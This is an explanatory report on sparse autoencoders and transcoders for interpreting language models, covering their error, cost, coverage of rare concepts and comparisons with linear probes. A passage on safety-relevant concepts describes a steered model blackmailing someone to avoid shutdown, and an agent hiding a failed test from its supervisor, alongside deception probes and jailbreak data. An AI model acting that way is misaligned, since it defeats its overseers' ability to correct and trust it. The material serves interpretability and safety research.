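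A dense signal can also make the error look smaller than it is. In some models, a single direction accounts for a large share of the variance in activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so that it contributes less than 0.3% of the total error. If $w_1$ is its share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in everything else is approximately

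$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

For example, if the direction held 80% of the variance and the SAE left 10% of the total unexplained, about half of the variance outside that direction would be unexplained.

To test how much harm the direction does, the researchers added a bypass so that the SAE no longer had to represent it. This lowered the error in everything else by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. A substantial part of the variance remained unexplained in all of them, so this direction is usually not the main cause of the error.

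### What the training objective rewards

The squared-error objective may also be part of the problem, because it favours high-variance directions whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 features for the highest-variance direction at one place in a model. Replacing the value along that direction with one from another input did not change the model's behaviour, except at the first token.

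In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), a component that accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's activation had most of the effect on the model's output. Swapping it for the same component of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything except that component was swapped. No independent group has yet replicated this result, and the experiments did not test whether SAEs fail to reconstruct that component.

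Low error also doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial data with 3,200 known features and dictionaries of the same size. An SAE with one common design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the features. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on each token, recovered 99.9% of them. In a harder version, where some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones.

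The sparsity penalty also creates a fault that need not increase reconstruction error. Every text about algebra is also about mathematics, so a dictionary can use one active feature instead of two by including the mathematics direction in its algebra feature. The mathematics feature then stays off on texts about algebra, and anyone who uses it to find texts about mathematics will miss the ones about algebra. *A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption and finds it in hundreds of SAEs for language models.

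An SAE can have a low reconstruction error even on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of open models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, the reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models. But features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained models became less token-specific in later layers. Some of the variance that dictionaries explain may therefore come from patterns in the text that pass through any network. If so, the error could contain a disproportionate share of what the model learned, although Heap and colleagues did not test this.

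### What the error does to circuits

An error node's influence in an attribution graph could come from rare features, badly approximated manifolds or dense signals, and the graph does not show which. Researchers cannot leave out the error nodes, because the local replacement model would then no longer exactly match the original model and could predict a different token.

Researchers can trace some of an SAE's error to earlier parts of the model. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer, and each reconstruction explained between 6% and 10% of the error. An attribution graph could show this portion as influence from interpretable features, but most of the error would still have no known source.

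### Remedies and their price

Researchers can train an SAE to preserve the model's output rather than match its activations. This end-to-end training runs the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction and reduces the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones. In an experiment by Braun and colleagues, an end-to-end SAE used 2 features for the inert direction instead of 593. End-to-end SAEs also preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

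End-to-end SAEs have a larger reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs, and later layers may reach the right output by a different computation from the original model's. That would be a serious flaw in a tool for finding circuits, so one variant also penalises errors in later layers. Lee and Heimersheim expected the features of end-to-end SAEs to affect GPT-2's output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs, but found that they did not.

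Another remedy is to keep the dictionary but choose the active features better. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search that picks features one at a time for each activation. This reduced total error by 3% to 5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. The search also takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder.

Changing the activation function has brought larger gains in some tests, such as the comparison of Cross-Layer TopK with JumpReLU on Qwen3-8B-Base. Longer training may improve a dictionary without visibly changing its error. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in a small model trained on arithmetic, reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the directions in dictionaries trained from different random starting points kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. Stopping when the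 loss levels off therefore gives a dictionary that depends heavily on its starting point.

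## What does a dictionary for a very large model cost?

Larger dictionaries usually have lower reconstruction error, so researchers' budgets partly determine how much of a model they can explain. They pay to run the model and collect its activations, store or stream those activations, train the dictionary, and label its features.

### Collecting and storing activations

For a developer, collecting activations takes much less compute than training the model. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the compute of training on it, because training adds a backward pass that takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and needs activations for 16 billion, collecting them takes about 0.04% of the training compute.

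Storage is harder, because a token takes up a few bytes as text, but its activation at one place in a model is a vector of thousands of numbers. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations of eight billion tokens at a single place filled about 110 terabytes. They stored the activations because they wanted to train several SAEs with different sparsity penalties on the same data. By their calculations, keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again.

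Reading the data back from disk can then become the bottleneck. An SAE has so few layers that it processes activations very quickly. Training just one on the 9-billion-parameter model required reading more than a gigabyte per second to avoid waiting for the disk. Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs share servers, which read each activation from disk once for many SAEs.

Other groups compute activations as they need them instead of storing them. Zhuo and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B-Base during dictionary training, kept 512 randomly chosen tokens from each text, and mixed them in a buffer of about 164,000 tokens. This needs almost no disk space, but it requires running the model again for every new training run.

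The volume of activation data grows with a model's width and depth. For a hypothetical frontier model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, transcoders need the input and output of every feed-forward block, which is 983,040 numbers per token, or 3.9 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing these activations for 16 billion tokens would take about 63 petabytes (63,000 terabytes).

### How training cost grows with the dictionary

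Many later estimates start from the scaling law in which Gao and colleagues summarised their experiments on GPT-4. It gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for an SAE with $n$ features of which $k$ are active on each token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

They fitted the numbers in the exponents to their results. The first term shrinks as a power of the dictionary's size, and it shrinks faster when more features may be active. The second term is a floor that no increase in size removes. With 32 active features, the formula reduces to roughly

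$$L \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

This gives an error of 0.36 for a million features, 0.30 for 16 million and 0.25 for a billion, although a billion features is far outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

The formula applies to SAEs trained until they stop improving, which takes more data for larger SAEs. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. The compute per token also grows with $n$, because the encoder has to calculate every feature's strength to find the few that are active. Total training compute therefore grows roughly as $n^{1.65}$, so doubling the dictionary size roughly triples the compute. Going from 16 million features to a billion would take about 900 times the compute to lower the error from 0.30 to 0.25. This may be an underestimate, because Gao and colleagues point out that the trend in tokens must break eventually, since there would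 otherwise be fewer and fewer training examples per feature. They lacked the compute to train their 16-million-feature SAE until it stopped improving, although they used 40 billion tokens.

In a comparison of GPT-4 with smaller models of the same design, larger models needed more features to reach the same error at a fixed number of active features, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. A dictionary size that works for a small model therefore cannot simply be reused for a frontier model.

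Later work mostly agrees on the slope but not on the floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole documents, and found that error fell as $n^{-0.12}$ to $n^{-0.18}$ with no floor in the formula. Against training compute $C$, error fell as $C^{-0.11}$ to $C^{-0.16}$, so halving the error would take between 76 and about 550 times the compute. Zhuo and colleagues found an 11% drop per doubling for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which corresponds to $n^{-0.16}$, but they tested only 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, too narrow a range to reveal a floor. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues fitted $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$ for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. On that curve the error falls quickly at first, and a dictionary with a million features is already within about 0.03 of the floor. The compute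 budget for a frontier model depends heavily on which curve applies, because near a floor extra compute barely reduces the error.

Some of the compute used to train a dictionary goes to dead features, which never activate. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of features died without precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-feature SAE by initializing each encoder vector parallel to its decoder direction and adding a training term that has dead features reconstruct some of the remaining error. In a comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, 41% of a CLT's features were dead with JumpReLU and 3% with Cross-Layer TopK.

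### The size of a cross-layer transcoder

CLTs are much larger than SAEs because each feature needs a separate output direction for every layer it can write to. Features in the first layer can write to all $L$ layers, those in the second to $L-1$, and so on, which makes $L(L+1)/2$ decoder blocks. With $F$ features per layer and a model of width $d$, the number of decoder weights is

$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2} \times F \times d$$

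Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained on it has 65,536 features per layer, so its decoder has 136 × 65,536 × 2,048 weights. That is about 18 billion, or some fifteen times the model's parameter count. The encoder adds only about 2 billion.

The hypothetical 60-layer model has 1,830 decoder blocks. With a million features per layer, a CLT for it would need about 15 trillion decoder weights, more than five times the size of Kimi K3. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same number of features, would need about half a trillion. At two bytes per weight, the CLT's decoder would take up 30 terabytes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two more numbers for every weight, bringing the total to 90 terabytes. Storing this would take over 1,100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for activations.

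A million features per layer may also be too few, since nobody knows how many features a model needs for its rarer concepts.

### What published projects have spent

The 2024 Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, saved about 22 petabytes of activations, and used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. An SAE with 131,000 features processed 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so eight billion tokens would take about a day. The total was large because they covered every layer of two models at three places per layer and repeated the training at several sparsity levels, which brought the number of released SAEs to over 2,000. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, they covered only three layers.

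Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters with both SAEs and transcoders. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters in total. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes the training and lists the dictionaries for each model. Only the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models have CLTs. The larger models have crosscoders, dictionaries that share one set of features among several layers, but these span only four layers.

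In 2026, two groups reported training CLTs on open models. Draye and colleagues trained theirs on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, released a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has a width of 4,096. By the formula above, that CLT has about 89 billion decoder weights.

| Project | Model | Coverage | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|
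| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | SAE at one layer, 16 million features | 40 billion tokens, not trained to convergence |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, up to 27B | SAEs at every layer up to 9B, three layers at 27B | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, 22 petabytes |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, up to 27B | SAEs and transcoders at every layer, CLTs up to 1B | 110 petabytes, over a trillion trained parameters |
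| Draye and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | CLT for all 16 layers | 300 million tokens, 17 hours on 8 H100s |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT for all 36 layers | 3.2 billion tokens |

Goodfire's SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a much bigger open model than any of these, covers only one layer. So far, researchers have accepted less coverage to work on larger models, and the open models with a full CLT have at most 8 billion parameters.

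### Labelling and checking the features

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions, called features. To label them, researchers usually collect the texts on which each feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. Draye and colleagues collect these texts in one pass over, for example, 10 million tokens, with each GPU handling its own share of the features. A feature that appears on average less than once in 10 million tokens will often have no examples.

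The descriptions are affordable. At 2,000 tokens of examples per feature and a dollar per million tokens, describing the 60 million features of the hypothetical CLT would cost about $120,000. But the work takes time. Five weeks after the release of the second Gemma Scope, its labels were still unfinished, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page gave 26 January 2026 as the expected completion date.

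Checking a label costs more than writing it. The label "stop" may fit every example of a feature that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". Catching this error requires testing the label on texts where the feature is inactive, which Gao and colleagues found extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge. They used a cheaper method based on word patterns, which can express only very simple explanations. Evaluating the dictionary as a whole also takes compute. Shi and colleagues report that an audit of one popular benchmark used 500 to 650 H100-hours for evaluation, compared with about 84 for training the dictionaries it evaluated.

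### Ways to spend less

Sparse decoding saves compute without changing the result. Only a few features are active on each token, so a program can look up just their decoder weights and skip the rest. Gao and colleagues calculate that this reduces compute by up to a factor of six for an SAE. Most of the remaining compute goes to the encoder, which still has to compute a value for every feature. The gain is potentially larger for a CLT because its decoder is much bigger. McDougall and colleagues estimate that sparse decoding makes a CLT's compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. In a benchmark on 128 GPUs, Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster, partly because the GPUs also had less data to exchange. The number of weights stays the same, so memory remains a problem.

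Sharding splits a dictionary among many GPUs so that it fits in memory. Training on several GPUs usually gives each one a full copy of the dictionary, which stops working once a copy no longer fits. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE 512 ways, and Draye and colleagues give each GPU a subset of the features. Sharding makes large dictionaries possible but doesn't reduce the compute needed to train them, and the GPUs spend part of their time communicating.

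Other savings reduce accuracy. Draye and colleagues cut the storage for their Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by storing activations as 8-bit numbers and compressing the files, but the rounding introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error, so the dictionary learns to reproduce slightly wrong activations. A low-rank decoder would store each large decoder block as the product of two thin matrices. In the hypothetical CLT, a rank of 512 would make the decoder about 16 times smaller. But all the features of one layer together could then influence a given later layer along at most 512 independent directions out of 8,192, which may be too few for features that do different things.

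Covering fewer layers saves the most. A crosscoder that spans four layers needs 10 decoder blocks, while one for all 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model would need 1,953. *Group-SAE* (2024) makes a smaller reduction by training SAEs for groups of layers. But skipped layers still contribute to the computation, so a researcher can see a feature appear at a covered layer but not the steps in between that produced it.

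Researchers can also start training from an existing dictionary. McDougall and colleagues initialized their multi-layer dictionaries with features from trained single-layer SAEs, skipping any that closely resembled a feature already chosen. Many feature directions changed little during training. The team takes this as a sign that the starting values were good, but training may also have been too short to move them.

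They reused dictionaries for chat models in the same way. After training SAEs on the base models, they trained them a little further on conversations, citing earlier evidence that most features survive chat training. This takes much less compute than training new SAEs from scratch. It works best for what the two models share, but safety researchers are often looking for the few things that chat training changed.

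Smaller projects often train on less data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on up to 500 million tokens, while Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion at the same layer.

### Compared with the budget of a frontier model

The two CLT runs of 2026 allow a rough estimate of the compute needed for the hypothetical CLT with 15 trillion weights. Draye and colleagues used 136 GPU-hours. Zhuo and colleagues measured 0.355 seconds for 8,192 tokens on 128 GPUs, and at that speed their 3.2 billion tokens would take about 4,900 GPU-hours. The second run had about five times as many weights and eleven times as many tokens, and it took 36 times as many GPU-hours, so compute grew a little more slowly than weights times tokens. If compute grows in proportion to that product, training the hypothetical CLT on 16 billion tokens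 would take four to six million GPU-hours, depending on which run is scaled up. A developer that keeps 100,000 GPUs busy for three months uses about 216 million GPU-hours, so the CLT would take 2% to 3% of the compute of such a run.

That figure covers one successful attempt. Zhuo and colleagues had to tune the sparsity penalty of their JumpReLU baseline over repeated runs, and a developer would face similar trial and error with each attempt costing millions of dollars. GPUs may also work less efficiently when more of them have to communicate. Still, a frontier developer could afford this, and money alone doesn't explain why the published CLTs for open models stop at 8 billion parameters.

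Whether a dictionary is worth its cost also depends on the expected benefit. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the interpretability team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like SAEs. It also recommends using the transcoders with 16,000 features per layer, rather than 262,000, to trace circuits in larger models, because the cost of the analysis can grow very large. A developer that paid for a huge dictionary would therefore also pay each time someone used it.

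Everyone else faces tighter limits. Zhuo and colleagues, who had 128 GPUs, say the cost of each run kept them from training larger CLTs. University groups can train a CLT for a billion-parameter model, as Draye and colleagues did. Open weights help only those with enough hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone fill 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Without a model's weights, outsiders cannot train a dictionary for it on any budget, test a published label on new text, or change a feature to see what happens. Gao and colleagues released a website for browsing the features of their GPT-4 dictionary, along with complete SAEs for the much smaller GPT-2. Anyone can read the examples OpenAI chose to show for GPT-4, but only people with access to its activations can find out which features are active on their own prompts.

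## Can dictionaries find rare concepts, including those that matter for safety?

Word counts closely follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Concepts probably follow a similar pattern, with a few common ones and many rare ones. Larger dictionaries capture more of the rare concepts, but the compute required grows quickly. Some of the concepts that safety researchers care about most may be rare.

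### Why training favours common concepts

Michaud and colleagues show the effect in a simplified case, where each feature is either absent or present at strength 1 and features do not overlap. If the dictionary has no entry for a feature, the squared error is 1 whenever the feature appears. If it has one, it reconstructs the feature perfectly and pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. For a feature that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, an entry therefore lowers the average loss by

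$$p\,(1-\lambda)$$

A dictionary with $N$ entries minimizes its loss by covering the $N$ most common features. Learning a feature that appears once in 10,000 tokens reduces the loss 100,000 times as much as learning one that appears once in a billion, regardless of how much either matters to people.

Sometimes a model may have no feature for a rare concept. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on the open models OLMo and GPT-J, in which linear representations of factual relations formed only when subject and object occurred together often enough in the training data. If a concept is absent from a dictionary, the dictionary may therefore have missed it, or the model may never have learned a separate direction for it.

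### What the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained

Templeton and colleagues made the first measurement of this kind on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer and counted a feature as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
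| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether its dictionaries covered a concept by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase that names the concept and taking the five most active features on the last token. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether a description specifically picked out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

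Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared the results with how often each name appeared in the training data. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was slightly below

$$p_{50\%} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features. For the largest dictionary this is about one in 12 million tokens. The rule held for all three dictionaries and was similar across the four categories.

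The experiment tested single words with few other meanings, so its result may not hold for abstract concepts. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a concept's frequency in the SAEs' data from the effect of its frequency in Sonnet's. A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

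The number of live features also depends on the sample size. A feature that responds only to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens and being counted as dead. Checking the rule for concepts this rare would take a much larger sample.

### A concept that appears once in a billion tokens

A concept that occurs once per billion tokens appears about 15,000 times in the training data of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. It appears only about 40 times in the training data of an SAE trained on 40 billion tokens, the number Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. At 8,192 tokens per training step, the concept appears in about 40 of almost five million steps.

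By the rule above, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have a 50% chance of including the concept. If 65% of its features were dead, as in the largest Claude dictionary, it would need almost three billion features in total.

A dictionary large enough to include rare concepts would also need more training data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a feature must appear a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the tokens required grow in proportion to the number of features. The 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 had about 15 million live features. If the rule holds for GPT-4, the rarest concepts this SAE could learn appeared about 2,700 times in its training data. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear that many times in about 2.7 trillion tokens.

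Collecting those activations would take about 6% of the compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens. Training the SAE would take about 4,500 times the compute of the GPT-4 SAE run, because the features and the tokens both grow 67-fold. That is about five times the earlier estimate from the GPT-4 scaling law, in which tokens grow more slowly than features. Both estimates could be too high if an SAE can learn a feature from far fewer than 2,700 examples.

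### What researchers have measured since

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, tokens outside the 10,000 most common make up about 80% of the vocabulary but account for only 27.8% of the first-layer features that respond to a single token. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports that in tests on artificial data with 50,000 groups of features, separate training runs agreed well on common features, but the rarest came out differently each time or not at all.

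Larger dictionaries do not always match human concepts better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAE features with concepts that people labelled in photographs. For one design, BatchTopK, the match was best at 512 features and declined at larger sizes. The researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE, because that score also rises with dictionary size and would otherwise make large dictionaries look better than they are.

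*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features with Zipf-like frequencies. None of the SAE designs scored perfectly. Even the rarest features had a base frequency of about one in 2,000 samples, so each would appear some 100,000 times during training. The benchmark shows that SAEs have trouble with features far more common than the rarest ones in real models.

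### Why safety-relevant concepts may be rare

Some safety-relevant concepts are common in text because people often write about lying and crime. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and even their smallest dictionary had one for unsafe code. They warn against reading much into these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

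An auditor usually needs a narrower feature, such as one that becomes active when a model decides to hide a failed test from its supervisor. That may happen only when the model works as an agent with tools, and almost never in the web text used to train most dictionaries. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected a similar gap in their Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models. They had trained these SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model.

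Splitting leaves fewer examples of a rare concept for each dictionary entry. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites measurements in which SAEs split one underlying feature across 1.5 to 3 entries on average. If the 40 occurrences in the example were spread evenly over 2.5 entries, each would get only 16. Absorption can hide a concept even when it has its own feature. For example, a deception feature can stay off on phishing emails because a phishing feature already includes the deception direction.

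Features with similar descriptions can also play different roles. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic examined several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally refuses. Strengthening one feature made it blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. Similar texts activated all of these features, but the features connected to different later features. Some of the later features were about describing desperate acts, and one was apparently about carrying them out. This work was preliminary and covered only a handful of features.

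### Ways to reach the tail without a giant dictionary

Researchers can make a rare concept more common by choosing the training data. Suppose a domain makes up a thousandth of all text and contains every mention of our once-in-a-billion concept. Forty million tokens from that domain then contain the same 40 mentions as 40 billion tokens of general text, and under the Claude rule, a dictionary needs a million live features instead of a billion.

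Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started from 9,200 tokens of physics text and used a search model to retrieve 13.9 million similar tokens from a general corpus. They fine-tuned an existing SAE for the open model Gemma 2B on these, and its features covered more of the rare physics tokens than those of an SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus. They also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to tokens with a high loss:

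$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

If nine tokens have a loss of 1 and a tenth, containing a concept the dictionary lacks, has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.4. The tilted loss is 2.85 at $t = 1$ and approaches 5 as $t$ grows, so reducing the tenth token's loss matters much more. Features trained with the tilted loss detected more concepts but gave less precise control over each one.

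Muhamed and colleagues used specialised SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 12.5%. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later pointed out that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this task, so the result is weaker evidence for SAEs.

An entire dictionary can also be trained on one domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's SAEs with the same number of active features, and had features for conditions such as infectious mononucleosis. They also left less linear error, which is expected if some of that error comes from rare features. But 183,000 of the 195,000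 training examples come from one collection of medical exam questions, and text this uniform is probably easier to reconstruct.

Another option is to leave the general SAE unchanged and train a second, small SAE on its reconstruction error. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, added 1,024 features this way, with about five active on each token, and trained them on a billion tokens per domain.

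| Text | Variance explained, Qwen-2.5-7B | Variance explained, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% → 72% | 55% → 70% |
| Russian | 46% → 73% | 66% → 71% |
| UN debates | 69% → 77% | 67% → 76% |

With the add-on, results on general text changed by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE on UN debates let it explain more of that domain (85%), but its performance on general text fell from 72% to 52%. The add-on can learn only what the general SAE fails to reconstruct, so it does little about absorption, which may not increase reconstruction error.

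All of these remedies require researchers to know which domain to search. Model diffing avoids this by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning to find whatever the training changed. One method trains a crosscoder on both models' activations, with one list of features and a separate direction in each model for every feature. Features with a direction in only one model are candidates for what the fine-tuning added or removed. However, a sparsity penalty on the length of both directions can shrink a weak one to zero, so a feature that both models share may look new. The comparison also needs inputs that trigger the new behaviour, so rare agent settings remain a problem.

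### Google DeepMind's comparison with probes

If researchers know which concept they want to find and have labelled examples, they can skip the dictionary and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the raw activations. They can train it on as many examples as they like, even if the concept is rare in ordinary text.

Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful but, for instance, only asked for a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making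 harmless prompts look harmful.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. No single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts well, even on the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half of this gap, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

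Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC was less than 0.001 below the original probe's on the training data but 0.048 below it on the unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction error contained some of the information that let the original probe generalise.

SAEs did help clean the data. One of the best features for telling the two kinds of prompt apart responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes, which probably improved the linear probe too.

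Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe here. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. A reader added that the model's notion of harm may differ from the one in the labels, so an SAE could represent the model's notion correctly and still do worse than the probe. He suggested that a fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

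In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SAE features did poorly as classifiers even though the benchmark's own features are linear directions by construction and the labels match them exactly. A mismatch between human and model concepts can't explain this result, so at least part of the weakness lies in the SAEs.

Other comparisons gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve performance. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy in two Gemma 2 models. The probe on SAE features was less accurate than the one on raw activations but easier to interpret, because it put most of its weight on a few features.

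Probes have weaknesses of their own. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 labelled examples per class were enough to find a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models. But the direction found from activations at the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one found from the maximum over all tokens, so a probe's direction need not be the one the model uses. The study did not test inputs designed to fool the probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe on a one-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.999 for deceptive answers. The researchers then tested such probes on answers in eight other styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm, and retrained some on four of the styles to see whether their fragility came from the training data.

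A probe also can't find a problem that nobody thought to label. After the comparison, Nanda thought most of the good uses of SAEs were in discovery, and *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for that use. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unforeseen problems. He put more weight on cases where no dataset can isolate what we want to detect, such as distinguishing a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes.

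## Can researchers study a model's own neurons instead of building dictionaries?

Researchers build dictionaries because individual neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. If most neurons don't, much of the cost and error described so far is avoidable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons don't mix unrelated concepts, and that the field misread its evidence for superposition. Some of that evidence comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper he co-authored, which introduced superposition with an example from an image model. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis, and it has not been peer reviewed.

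### The classic evidence, reread

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

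He also revisited the example in *Zoom In* where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. At the time, he and Chris Olah assumed the network stored the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

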